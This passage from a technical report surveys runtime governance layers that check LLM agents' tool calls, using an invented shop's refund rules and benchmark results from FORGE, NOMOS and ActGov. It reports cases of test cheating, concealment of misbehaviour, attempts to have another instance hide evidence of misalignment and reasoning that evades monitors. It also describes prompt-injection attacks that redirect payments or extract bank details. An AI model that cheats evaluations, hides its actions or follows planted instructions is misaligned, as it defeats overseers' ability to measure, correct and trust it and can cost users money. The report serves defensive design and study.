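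How a policy is written affects how much useful work the agent can still do. The researchers used FORGE to enforce two policies on AgentDojo, in five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. The comparison agent's only defence was having the user's request repeated to it. Attacks on it succeeded 14.1% of the time, and it completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. One policy refused any consequential call once untrusted content had entered the agent's context. It cut successful attacks to 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The other policy checked whether the user had asked for the action and where its target came from. Attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time, and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. Both policies were tested with the same software and agent, so the difference comes from the policies.

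FORGE also helped on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with long written policies. Averaged over three models, with four trials of each task, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on 50 airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on 114 retail tasks. One model fell from 82.5% to 81.0% on the airline tasks. Palumbo and colleagues claim a formal guarantee for the monitor, provided that every relevant action passes through it, the recorded facts are accurate, and the person who writes the policy makes it express what they intended.

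### A calendar agent, from requirement to specification

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) derives a policy by hand, from hazard to rule. Its example is a calendar agent with tools to list events, update events and send e-mails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a meeting with a colleague. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its e-mail to the colleague. No attacker is involved, and each tool works properly.

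The researchers adapt STPA to find such hazards and derive two requirements. Notification e-mails must include only essential event details, with no private information unless the user authorises it. Whenever the agent updates an event, it must promptly notify all other attendees.

A program can't evaluate "essential" or "promptly", so each requirement becomes a specification. The privacy specification treats all details of an event as private from people who are not attending it, and applies at least the same restriction to anything derived from those details. No e-mail may contain data that is private from its recipient. The notification specification requires that one e-mail to each attendee directly follow each update. "Directly" is stricter than "promptly" and much easier to check, but the specification still needs refining, because with three attendees only one of the e-mails can come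 directly after the update.

Doshi and colleagues then sort the constraints into four tiers:

- **Block.** The layer always refuses a forbidden flow, such as private data going into an e-mail to someone outside the event.
- **Require.** Certain calls must happen, such as an e-mail to each attendee after an update.
- **Allow.** Safe calls go ahead without a question to the user, such as the first notification to each attendee.
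- **Confirm.** The user decides uncertain cases, such as whether an e-mail may include a private detail.

The tiers let a developer prompt people only when necessary, which matters because people who receive too many prompts stop reading them. The layer can block a flow only if it can identify which data is private and which tools send data outside, so the scheme depends on accurate tool labels.

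To see whether the rules worked together, the researchers described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Its analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a set size for any that break a rule. Without the policies, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside e-mail. With them, it found none. Harmless sequences, such as rescheduling an event and notifying the participants, remained possible, so the policies did not prevent leaks simply by blocking everything.

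The analyser searches only up to its bound, so it can miss violations that need a longer sequence. In the refund example, the $100 per-call limit appears to protect the order's total if the model allows only one refund per sequence, but the analyser can find a violating pair of $90 refunds if the model allows two. A larger bound gives more assurance, but a clean result still doesn't rule out violations in sequences longer than the bound. The analyser also checks only a model of the tools, and the real tools might behave differently or carry wrong labels. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the engine that would enforce these rules on a running agent.

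### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Computer scientists studied the kind of difference that separates the calendar agent's two specifications long before LLM agents. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider asked which policies a monitor could enforce by inspecting each action of a running program and terminating the program if the next action would break the policy. Basin (2012) summarises the finding that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property forbids some bad thing, and any run that violates it has an identifiable point at which the bad thing happened. The monitor can halt the program just before that point. The rule against private data in e-mails is a safety property, as are all four of the shop's rules in the table above.

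A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) gives the usual definition, which is that any finite sequence of actions can be extended into one that satisfies the property. "The attendees will eventually receive an e-mail" is an example. However long the agent delays, it might still send the e-mail at the next step, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Halting the agent doesn't help, because a stopped agent will never send it. For the shop, a layer that only refuses actions therefore cannot ensure that customers receive the refunds they are owed.

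Later researchers, including Bauer, Ligatti and Walker in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that can not only halt but also suppress an action or insert one of their own. According to the history in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), monitors that can both suppress and insert actions can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety ones. A calendar layer that can insert actions could send the missing notification itself from a fixed template.

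Builders can also replace "eventually" with a limit. The layer might refuse every other tool call until the notifications have gone out, which turns part of the requirement into a safety rule. The agent could still stop working and never send them. A deadline covers that case if the layer acts when it passes. For example, the shop's layer could hand a refund request to a person if it is still unresolved after a day. Monitors outside AI use similar rules. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds an operating system monitor from small automata, some for safety and others for bounded response, where one event must follow another within a limit.

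Other policies cannot be checked at runtime because a single run does not contain the evidence. For example, "The agent would have given the same refund to a customer with a different name" depends on what would have happened in a different run. The shop can test this by running the agent on matched cases, but the layer cannot check it while handling one customer's request. This is another reason to keep fairness requirements out of the runtime rules and cover them in testing and audits.

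### Compiling a written policy automatically

Writing rules by hand is slow, and a large company may have hundreds of pages of policy. An LLM can draft the rules, but the drafts contain mistakes that a strict program will enforce. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for their three agents. The rules caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented law-breaking in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the paper reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, but it also describes the 95.56% as the share of risky cases stopped, which is a different measure from precision.

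Some of the rules were too narrow. When asked to protect critical configuration files, the model listed only the files in its examples. It also applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. The model turned a vague instruction against pouring liquids "to prevent unsafe results" into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant.

NOMOS tries to catch faulty draft rules before they go into use. It splits the policy into clauses, then has an LLM choose a condition for each clause from a fixed list and name the tools it applies to. Because the LLM's answers vary, NOMOS runs this step five times and keeps the results that appear in a majority of runs. Ordinary code then checks each candidate against the tools' published descriptions, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and writes out the rest as rules. Decisions at runtime don't involve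 an LLM.

The checks look for rules that could never work. In the retail policy of τ²-bench, "authenticate the user at the beginning" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in, including the two tools that log the user in, so no conversation could have got past login. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent looked up a flight's status. Other rules read a value that the tool does not accept.

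Yu and colleagues found such structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for the retailer. After removing these and merging many duplicates, they had 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the retailer. When they repeated the process on a separate set of candidates with all the checks turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A stronger commercial model also produced defective rules, so the checks are still needed with a better LLM.

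A rule can pass every structural check and still be wrong. In a trial on a telecom policy, "check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent without the rules had succeeded. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Any team with past logs can run the same test before switching on a rule, and a rule that blocks nearly every successful case is worth rechecking.

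On τ²-bench, the compiled rules cut the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The researchers counted violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, not the compiled ones. Part of the airline result came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 instead of 353. Airline task success still rose from 39.2% to 47.6% on a single attempt. That difference was not statistically significant, but the improvement was significant when a task had to succeed two, three or four times in a row. Retail task success hardly changed.

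The tests on AgentDojo show where this approach prevents the agent from completing ordinary tasks. For the bank, the rules reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to zero, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. For a workplace chat system, they reduced successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules let the agent act mainly on people, channels and links that the user had named. Bank customers usually name the person they want to pay, or have paid them before. Chat users ask for things like a summary of an article that a colleague posted, and the agent has to find the link by reading the chat. The rules can't distinguish a legitimate link found this way from one planted by an attacker.

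Two cautions apply to these numbers. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote them, and they wrote the ones for the chat system knowing what the attacks were. They also published the rules but kept the compiler and the runtime gate proprietary.

### Vague terms, conflicts and missing cases

A vague clause can make an agent's measured compliance depend on how the clause is read. The τ²-bench airline policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before any change to a booking. If the customer says yes to a list of three changes, that could count as confirmation of all three or of only the first. The unprotected agent broke the policy in 66.3% of its changes under the stricter reading and 36.8% under the looser one. The LLM could not have settled which reading was right, because the policy does not specify it. The policy's owner has to choose a reading and write it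 down, ideally with an example of a call that should pass and one that should not.

Ordinary words can also be misread. Given the rule "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", NOMOS blocked every call to the flight-update tool for those bookings. But the agent also uses that tool for cabin upgrades, which the same policy permits elsewhere. The shop's "$100 per order" rule is easier to apply, but someone must still decide whether delivery charges count and how to treat payments in other currencies.

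Rules written separately may conflict. In FORGE, a denial overrides any permission, which is predictable and errs towards caution. This can still leave a customer without a refund, so the shop should send the case to a person when one rule requires a refund and another forbids it. Some conflicts are harder to see because neither rule is wrong alone. If the agent may issue a refund only after e-mailing a confirmation, and may send the confirmation only after issuing the refund, it can do neither. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks examine one rule at a time and would miss a pair like this. Testing a few normal cases against the full set of rules would reveal it.

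Missing rules are harder to notice because nothing fails when they are absent. Of the 40 retail violations that got past NOMOS, 21 concerned two clauses that had never become rules, one on where a refund may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Palumbo and colleagues recommend comparing the two documents in both directions to make sure that every clause has at least one rule and every rule has a clause that justifies it. A clause without a rule may be fine if someone has assigned it to design or human procedure and recorded that decision.

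Rule writers must also decide what happens when a fact is missing. Under the prohibition "block the refund if the total is over $100", a refund goes through when the lookup fails, because the condition is not true if the total is unknown. The same rule written as a precondition, "allow the refund only if the total is at most $100", blocks it. For this reason, NOMOS prefers preconditions for confirmations and authorisations. The words "total is known" give the running-total rule above the same protection.

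Finally, some actions will match no rule. AgentSpec lets them proceed, while FORGE leaves the default to whoever deploys it. Allowing by default keeps the agent useful, but a newly added tool then runs unchecked until somebody writes a rule for it. Refusing by default avoids this but blocks harmless requests that nobody thought to list. The shop can set the default separately for each tool. A call to read_order for the current customer's order may go ahead, a call to issue_refund needs a rule that permits it, and a call to any new tool goes to the support manager until the shop has written rules for that tool.

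## Building an accurate model of the agent and its surroundings

If any amount in the shop's running total is wrong, the layer can apply the running-total rule correctly and still allow a refund that it should refuse. These amounts are part of the layer's process model, and a builder has to decide where each one comes from.

### What the layer has to know

A layer needs five kinds of facts. For the invented shop, the table lists the source of each kind, what makes the facts outdated, and how the resulting error would show up.

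| Fact | Source | How it goes stale | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Tests of the exact model version in use, with the shop's own tools | The provider updates the model, or a developer gives it new instructions | The agent reaches a result by a route that the layer does not check |
| Which tools and credentials it holds | The live configuration, including every key that can reach the payment system | A developer extends a tool, or an old key stays valid | Payments appear that match no call the layer allowed |
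| What it has done | The layer's log of decisions, matched to tool results | A result arrives late or not at all | The layer allows the same refund twice |
| The state of the systems it touches | A query to the order records and the payment system | An employee refunds an order by hand | The layer's total differs from the payment system's total |
| What the user authorised | The customer's own messages and the manager's recorded approvals | The customer withdraws a request, or an approval outlives its purpose | Someone disputes an action that the log lists as authorised |

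The shop will notice some of these errors sooner than others. If the layer overstates what the shop has refunded, it turns away a customer who is owed money, and the customer complains. If it understates the total, the customer is happy and the agent reports success, so the mistake can stay hidden until somebody checks the accounts. The shop therefore has to check for understated totals, for example by comparing the layer's record with the payment system's every night.

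The layer should record who authorised what and for which order, not just whether authorisation was given, because customers cannot approve their own refunds.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

People who argue that a controller needs a model often cite the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, proved it for a simple arrangement. The system is in some state *s*, the regulator responds with *r*, and the two together determine an outcome *z*. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

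H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the same outcome occurs every time, and it rises as the outcomes spread out. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator achieves a lower H(Z).

All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Suppose two of them, r₁ and r₂, led to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other could then make the outcomes more unequal in frequency, which would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not have been optimal. The regulator could therefore drop all but one response in each state without any loss, and the simplest optimal regulator does so. Its response is then a function of the system's state, h: S → R, which makes it a "model" of the system.

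The good regulator theorem establishes less than its title suggests. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth explains that "model" means only that the regulator's output is a deterministic function of the system's state. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which counts as good because the temperature hardly varies. Similarly, if a runtime governance layer refused every refund in a shop, the outcome would always be the same, so its entropy would be zero. The layer's response would be a constant function of the shop's state, and therefore a deterministic one. The layer would count as a good regulator and a model of the shop, even though it held no information about any order.

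The theorem also leaves out many regulators that work well. A regulator that chose at random between two equally effective responses would do as well as the simplest regulator without being a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes the theorem as proven only in limited settings. For a builder, the most important gap is that the theorem gives no way to tell whether a model is accurate enough. The proof lets the response depend on the system's true state, but a governance layer has only a stored estimate of that state.

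A simpler argument does support the model condition. Suppose one order has no earlier refunds and another has $80 of them, and the agent requests a $40 refund on each. The layer should allow the first request and escalate the second. If it stores the same information about both orders, it has to treat them alike and will get one wrong. The process model must therefore contain every distinction that the right decision depends on. Conant and Ashby add that if the system's statistics change over time, the model has to change with them.

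Feedback can replace some of this information. In the discussion of *A straightforward explanation*, Richard Kennaway objects that the theorem does not apply to an ordinary thermostat, because it measures the outcome, the room's temperature, rather than the weather outside. Conant and Ashby say the theorem does cover such regulators, in a weaker form. Either way, as Kennaway points out, a heating controller with a thermometer does not need the figures for the walls, the heater and the people in the room that it would need without one.

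A thermostat can let the room cool slightly before it acts, but a shop may never recover a wrong refund. Conant and Ashby make the same distinction with a cow in an icy wind. The cow's brain can raise heat production after its blood cools, but its skin senses the cold earlier, so the cow normally warms itself before its blood temperature falls. A governance layer needs both kinds of control. Its model must be good enough to stop a bad refund before payment, and it must use confirmations from the payment system to find the model's mistakes.

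### Evidence from tools and users

The agent is the most convenient source for most of these facts. It can report which order it is working on, why a refund is due and that the payment went through. But the agent is also part of what the layer controls. If it has misread an order number, its explanation will contain the same mistake, and the explanation may repeat an attacker's claims if the agent read an e-mail with planted instructions.

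Models also sometimes hide what they have done. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and noted a tendency to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. Written reasoning has also become a less reliable sensor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there, although these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring.

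A decision can depend on the agent's own account without anyone noticing. In one of Jin's examples, a support agent's reply to a customer goes out automatically if its "confidence" is at least 0.9. The check runs outside the model, but the confidence value is one of the arguments the model proposes, so a model that is confidently wrong passes.

Human approvers have a similar weakness. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how even a careful reviewer who reads an agent's rationale before or alongside its code may confirm the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. This is another possibility that the analysts have not confirmed, but guarding against it takes little effort. The shop can show the manager the order and its payment history first, then the agent's reasons.

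Tool results and users' messages are better evidence, if the layer uses them only for what they can establish. A confirmation from the payment system is good evidence that a payment happened. An e-mail that a tool retrieves is also a tool result, but it is evidence only that somebody wrote it. A customer's message establishes what the customer asked for, but not whether the parcel really arrived broken.

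The record of past actions should come from the layer's own log. Jin's design gives each proposed call a stable identifier and logs the permission decision, the start of execution and its end, in that order. If a refund has a start entry but no end entry, its outcome is unknown, and it stays in the order's total as allowed but unpaid. The agent's account is still useful as a cross-check. If the agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through but the log contains no such payment, a person should look at the case.

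### ActGov: reducing a history to records

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes a layer that tracks where each value in a tool call came from. The software first reduces the proposed call and the agent's history to a fixed set of records, each with a small number of possible values. It then applies its rules only to those records, not to the raw conversation.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to pay rent to a named account. While working on the task, the agent opens a web page with a planted instruction to pay someone else, and it proposes that payment. ActGov handles the proposal in five steps.

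1. **It fixes the task's permissions.** From the user's original request, ActGov works out the smallest set of tools and resources that the task needs. A call outside that set goes no further. Both payments fall inside it because the user did ask for a payment.
2. **It fills in the records that ordinary code can compute.** These include whether the action is high-risk, whether it sends money or data outward and whether an earlier step left an approval outstanding. Again, the two payments look the same.
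3. **It uses an LLM to fill in records that depend on meaning.** For each argument, the LLM picks a provenance (an origin) from six options: named by the user, taken from a trusted document of the task, derived from the task's context, injected by untrusted content, generated by the model, or unknown. The LLM only labels the argument and does not decide whether the payment may proceed. The rent account was "named by the user", and the other account was "injected by untrusted content".
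4. **It combines records with simple logic.** One combined record holds the origins that are acceptable for an argument in a given role, such as the recipient of a payment.
5. **It applies the rules.** Some rules deny an action outright. Others send it to a person, for example when the origin of a value is uncertain. Here the untrusted account leads to a denial, and the rent goes through.

The records cover seven subjects: the action, the task's permissions, the arguments, the history, the security of outside destinations, the stage of the task, and what Zhang and colleagues call binding. A binding record states whether a target the user did not name was legitimately found during the task. If the user had asked the agent to look up the landlord's account number in an earlier message, a binding record could support the payment. Binding records address the problem NOMOS had in the workplace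 chat test, where its rules could not tell a colleague's link from an attacker's.

An LLM drafts the rules before deployment, using tool specifications, harmless tasks and failures observed under attack. The Z3 solver then searches for a combination of record values that would make the rules produce a decision that breaks a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the draft goes back for repair. Otherwise, the requirement holds for every combination, and administrators review the rules before use. The proof doesn't establish that the labels are correct, so if the LLM marks the attacker's account as "named by the user", the rules will allow the payment.

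Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to take legitimate targets from the material they read. On AgentDyn, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from between 3.6% and 11.1%, depending on the model, to at most 0.7%. The share of ordinary tasks completed did not change for one model, fell by about three percentage points for two others, and fell from 76.7% to 60.0% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against any of the four models with ActGov, but each completed fewer ordinary tasks.

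Agents using any of the four rival defences completed at most 30% of ordinary tasks on AgentDyn. However, Zhang and colleagues had built ActGov's rules from half of each benchmark's attack cases, and the rivals had no such preparation. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro, the agent completed more ordinary tasks with the rival Progent than with ActGov (81.6% against 75.5%), and Progent let through 0.8% of attacks.

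The researchers also swapped the two sets of rules, which shows how closely they fit the tasks behind them. These are the results for DeepSeek-v4-pro:

| Tested on | Rules built from | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | No defence | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% |
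| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues say that the unfamiliar rules keep "absolute safety", but a layer that blocks nine out of ten ordinary tasks will also block nearly any attack, so the absence of successful attacks is weak evidence that it can recognise them. The rules transfer poorly, perhaps because many records in the catalogue describe particular situations, such as an agent verifying a GitHub account or choosing a discount link in a shop. A team that adopts this design should expect to write records for its own tools, and to see the layer refuse a lot of legitimate work whenever the agent takes on a new kind of task.

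### Labels on tools

A record such as "this action sends money outward" depends on someone describing the tool correctly. Many agents get these descriptions through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Doshi and colleagues, MCP provides only minimal, optional annotations and advises clients to treat tools as untrusted, so a governance layer cannot rely on MCP for the labels that the calendar agent's rules need.

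Doshi and colleagues propose making labels compulsory, with at least three for each tool:

- Capability states what the tool can do, such as read, write or execute.
- Confidentiality states whether the information is sensitive.
- Trust level states whether the tool's outputs are verified or untrusted.

Each label is a key-value pair, so a supplier can add others. A value can be "unsure", in which case the layer can ask the user. An "unsure" label is useful because a missing label doesn't show whether the supplier checked and found nothing or never checked.

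Doshi and colleagues think the labels are probably trustworthy for tools that a company builds itself. For tools from an open market, they suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring certification. Labels are currently claims by the tool's supplier, but the researchers hope that software will eventually check some of them against the tool's code.

In Agentao, Jin's program for running agents, a wrong label can let a tool past a safety check. Agentao separates registration, which makes a tool visible to the model, from authorisation, which uses the information recorded at registration to decide whether a particular call may run. In read-only mode, Agentao refuses every tool that lacks a read-only mark, so a tool that deletes files but carries the mark gets past that check. When no rule matches a call, Agentao asks for confirmation if the tool's description requires it and otherwise lets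 the call run, so a supplier who forgets to include that requirement has in effect granted permission.

Jin acknowledges this dependence. Descriptions may be incomplete, out of date, ambiguous or deliberately manipulated, and a runtime that rejects unknown tools still cannot predict everything a known tool will do. Jin recommends adding sandboxes, checks on where tools come from and reviews of their suppliers. The paper gives no measurements, so it does not show how often wrong descriptions cause wrong decisions.

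### One call, fifty refunds

A correct label can hide a change as well. In the invented shop, the developers add a batch mode to issue_refund so that staff can compensate everyone affected by a late delivery. The tool used to take one order and one amount. It now also accepts a list of further orders that receive the same amount:

```
issue_refund(order=1001, amount=40)
issue_refund(order=1001, amount=40, also=[1002, 1003, ..., 1050])
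```

The layer still reads only `order` and the single `amount` field. When the customer with order 1001 complains about the delay, the agent uses the new mode. The layer finds no earlier refunds on order 1001, adds $40 and allows the call. The payment system pays fifty customers a total of $2,000.

The rule is still correct, and the layer applied it correctly to order 1001, but it never checked the other 49 orders. If the shop had already refunded $80 on order 1017, that order has now received $120 without a person's approval. The layer's totals for the 49 orders are also $40 too low, so if the agent later requests $90 on order 1002, the layer will allow it even though this brings the real total to $130. Labels would not have helped, because issue_refund paid out money both before and after the change.

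The shop can refuse calls with fields that the layer does not recognise. It can also store a copy of the tool's parameters from the day it wrote the check, and block the tool if the current ones differ. Neither measure catches a change in what an existing field means, such as a switch from dollars to cents. To handle batches properly, the layer has to work out every payment that a call would cause:

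```
before issue_refund(call):
    if call has a field the layer does not recognise:
        escalate
    for each order that the call would pay:
        total = paid(order) + allowed_but_unpaid(order)
                + everything this call would pay on the order
        if total is unknown or total > 100:
            escalate the whole call
    allow
```

The checks for positive amounts and human approval are unchanged. The third term of the sum is the total the call would pay on an order, because the list could include the same order twice.

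Feedback gives the shop another chance to notice the error. The payment system sends fifty confirmations for what the layer logged as one refund, and a program that compares the confirmations with the log can stop the agent immediately. The $2,000 is already gone by then, but the shop can correct the 49 totals before they lead to further overpayments.

The corrected check would still allow the whole batch if every order stayed within $100. When each call paid only one customer, the shop never had to decide whether an agent should be able to spend $2,000 in one call. An accurate process model shows the layer what the call would do, but the shop still has to set a limit on how much one call can spend.

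### Capability as an uncertain quantity

The shop has to estimate how capable the agent is, because it cannot look this up as it can a tool's parameters. The choice of safeguards depends on that estimate. Watching only the calls to issue_refund may be enough if the agent would never find another way to pay, but it is not enough if the agent can find an old payment key in a log file and write a program to use it.

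METR measures capability with a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In other cases, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any public model that it had evaluated with the same agent software. The estimate it published in June 2026 depends on how one scores those attempts:

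| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the test suite can measure reliably. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

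METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how much work a model can do within the rules. But the builder of a governance layer also needs to know what the model can do when it breaks them. A model that extracts hidden source code has shown that it can exploit a weakness in its surroundings, which in deployment include the governance layer. The 11.3-hour figure leaves this ability out, so it is a poor basis for choosing safeguards. The 270-hour figure, which counts cheating as success, doesn't reliably measure working ability either, because finding a shortcut to an answer is different from doing weeks of work. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in deployment could differ from the rate in the test.

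*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats a wrong estimate of a deployed model's capabilities or autonomy as a hazard, in which the safeguards do not match the actual model. It derives two constraints. SC-4a requires safeguards and oversight to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy at all times. SC-4b requires the system to detect when the model exceeds what the safeguards can handle, and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover.

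Nobody can show that a system fully meets SC-4a while measurements vary as widely as METR's. A builder can come closer by recording capability as a range, with the model version and test date, and choosing safeguards for the top of that range. SC-4b is easier to implement in software. Before each session, the shop's layer can compare the model's version with the one the shop tested. If they differ, as they would after a model upgrade, the layer can limit the agent to read_order and pass all refunds to a person until the shop repeats the tests. A payment that matches no allowed call should trigger the same restriction, because the agent may have found a route that nobody thought it could find.

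The shop can also arrange its systems so that less depends on the estimate. If only the layer holds a key to the payment system, an agent that programs much better than its tests suggested still has no key, so the estimate can be further off before the shop loses money.

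## Choosing who decides: fixed rules, a model or a person

Even with an exact rule and an accurate record, the shop must still choose who applies the policy to each case. Suppose the invented shop receives three requests. One customer asks for $40 back on an order with no earlier refunds, and arithmetic shows that the amount is within the limit. Another writes, "Forget it, I'll keep the lamp", but the agent proposes a refund anyway. This amount is also within the limit, so the layer can find the mistake only by reading the message. The third customer wants $300 because a leaking parcel ruined a table. The shop's policy covers the goods it sells and does not mention damage to a customer's furniture, so a person with authority over the shop's money has to decide what the shop owes.

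A fixed rule can settle the amount in the first request, an LLM can probably settle the second request, and the third needs a person.

| | Fixed rule | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can judge | Whatever code can compute from the call and the records | What people meant in a conversation or document | Exceptions, competing interests and facts that nobody wrote down |
| Typical error | The same wrong answer every time a case recurs | Different answers to similar cases, or a vague remark read as consent | Approval without reading |
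| Cost | Time to write and maintain it, then almost nothing per call | From a fraction of a cent to a few cents per task | Minutes of paid attention |
| How it can be misled | False records, or an action that its writer left out | Planted instructions, or the agent's own persuasive account | A persuasive account, or a long run of harmless requests |

A rule gives the same answer every time, so an auditor can rerun it on old cases and predict its future decisions. A model can recognise the many ways customers change their minds, which no rule-writer could list. A person may know about a promise the shop made by phone after a courier's depot flooded. People can also answer for a decision to a customer or a court, and the law sometimes requires their oversight. Koch has a person decide ambiguous or high-impact cases by default.

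### Violations that look like success

An airline's cancellation tool may check only that a booking exists. If an agent cancels a ticket against the airline's policy, the tool still reports success, the agent tells the customer it's done, and no error appears. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of failures by gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the airline tasks of τ²-bench were silent in this way.

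They wrote four checks, called gates, in ordinary code. Before a tool changes any data, a gate reads the database and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One gate tests whether a booking qualifies for cancellation, and another tests whether a baggage change follows the allowance. The third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth stops the agent from changing a record it has not read.

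The researchers ran all 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without them, in otherwise identical software. With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. A repeat with 15 new runs of each task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The rise on the other 24 could be due to chance. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8.0% to 26.0%.

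Safety checks usually reduce the amount of useful work an agent completes, as several did in the AgentDojo tests. Here they increased it, because a forbidden change leaves the database in the wrong final state and the task fails. Rejecting the change keeps the database intact and gives the agent a chance to find a permitted way to complete the task.

Fixed rules also protect against some kinds of lying. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates solved this task in all 16 runs, while agents without them solved it in at most one of 16. The gate uses the booking record, so the false information doesn't affect its decision.

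But a fixed rule can also be consistently wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared every blocked call with the correct solution to its task. The cancellation gate had blocked 161 calls, all of them incorrect calls. The baggage gate had blocked 42, but 40 of those were correct. Removing the baggage gate from a larger set of five gates raised success by three points. The overall figure had looked good, so it would not have revealed this problem.

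The benchmark simulates a customer-service desk, with another LLM playing the customers. Reddy and colleagues concede that they have one positive result in one domain, and that they wrote and tested the gates on the same tasks. They did not try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt. Some of the gain may come from the reasons the gates return rather than from the blocking. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they ran that test only once.

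On eight retail tasks, where the tools already check the policy, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The difference could be due to chance, though a bug in one of the gates explains much of it. A builder should therefore find out what each tool already blocks before writing a rule for it.

### What to do after a refusal

When a gate only refuses actions, the agent has to find another way to do the task, and some agents cannot. In one of the airline tasks, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five runs. The Organizational Control Layer of Shi and colleagues goes further by replacing a forbidden action with a permitted one.

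The fall in unsafe executions from 88% to 0% was measured on one model, GPT-5.4, in 50 simulated price negotiations. The abstract attributes it to several models, but the paper reports unsafe rates only for this one. The agent must not sell its product below $90. An LLM wrote the 50 buyers, ten of each of five types. Some invent a family crisis to force the price down, some fish for the seller's bank details, and others plant instructions such as a fake system reset. The baseline seller, which acts with no checks, closed a deal in 94% of the negotiations, but only 12% ended in a deal with no broken constraint, compared with 96% with the layer.

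A separate run on the same kind of buyers shows which part of the layer produced the improvement:

| Seller | Executed violations | Valid deals |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 94% | 6% |
| Policy reminder in the prompt | 98% | 2% |
| Check on the minimum price only | 42% | 50% |
| All checks, blocking only | 0% | 62% |
| Full layer without replacement offers | 0% | 60% |
| Full layer | 0% | 94% |

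The reminder in the prompt did not help. Blocking removed every violation, and replacement offers then rescued about a third of the negotiations. For example, if the agent offers $85, the layer changes the offer to $90 and the negotiation continues.

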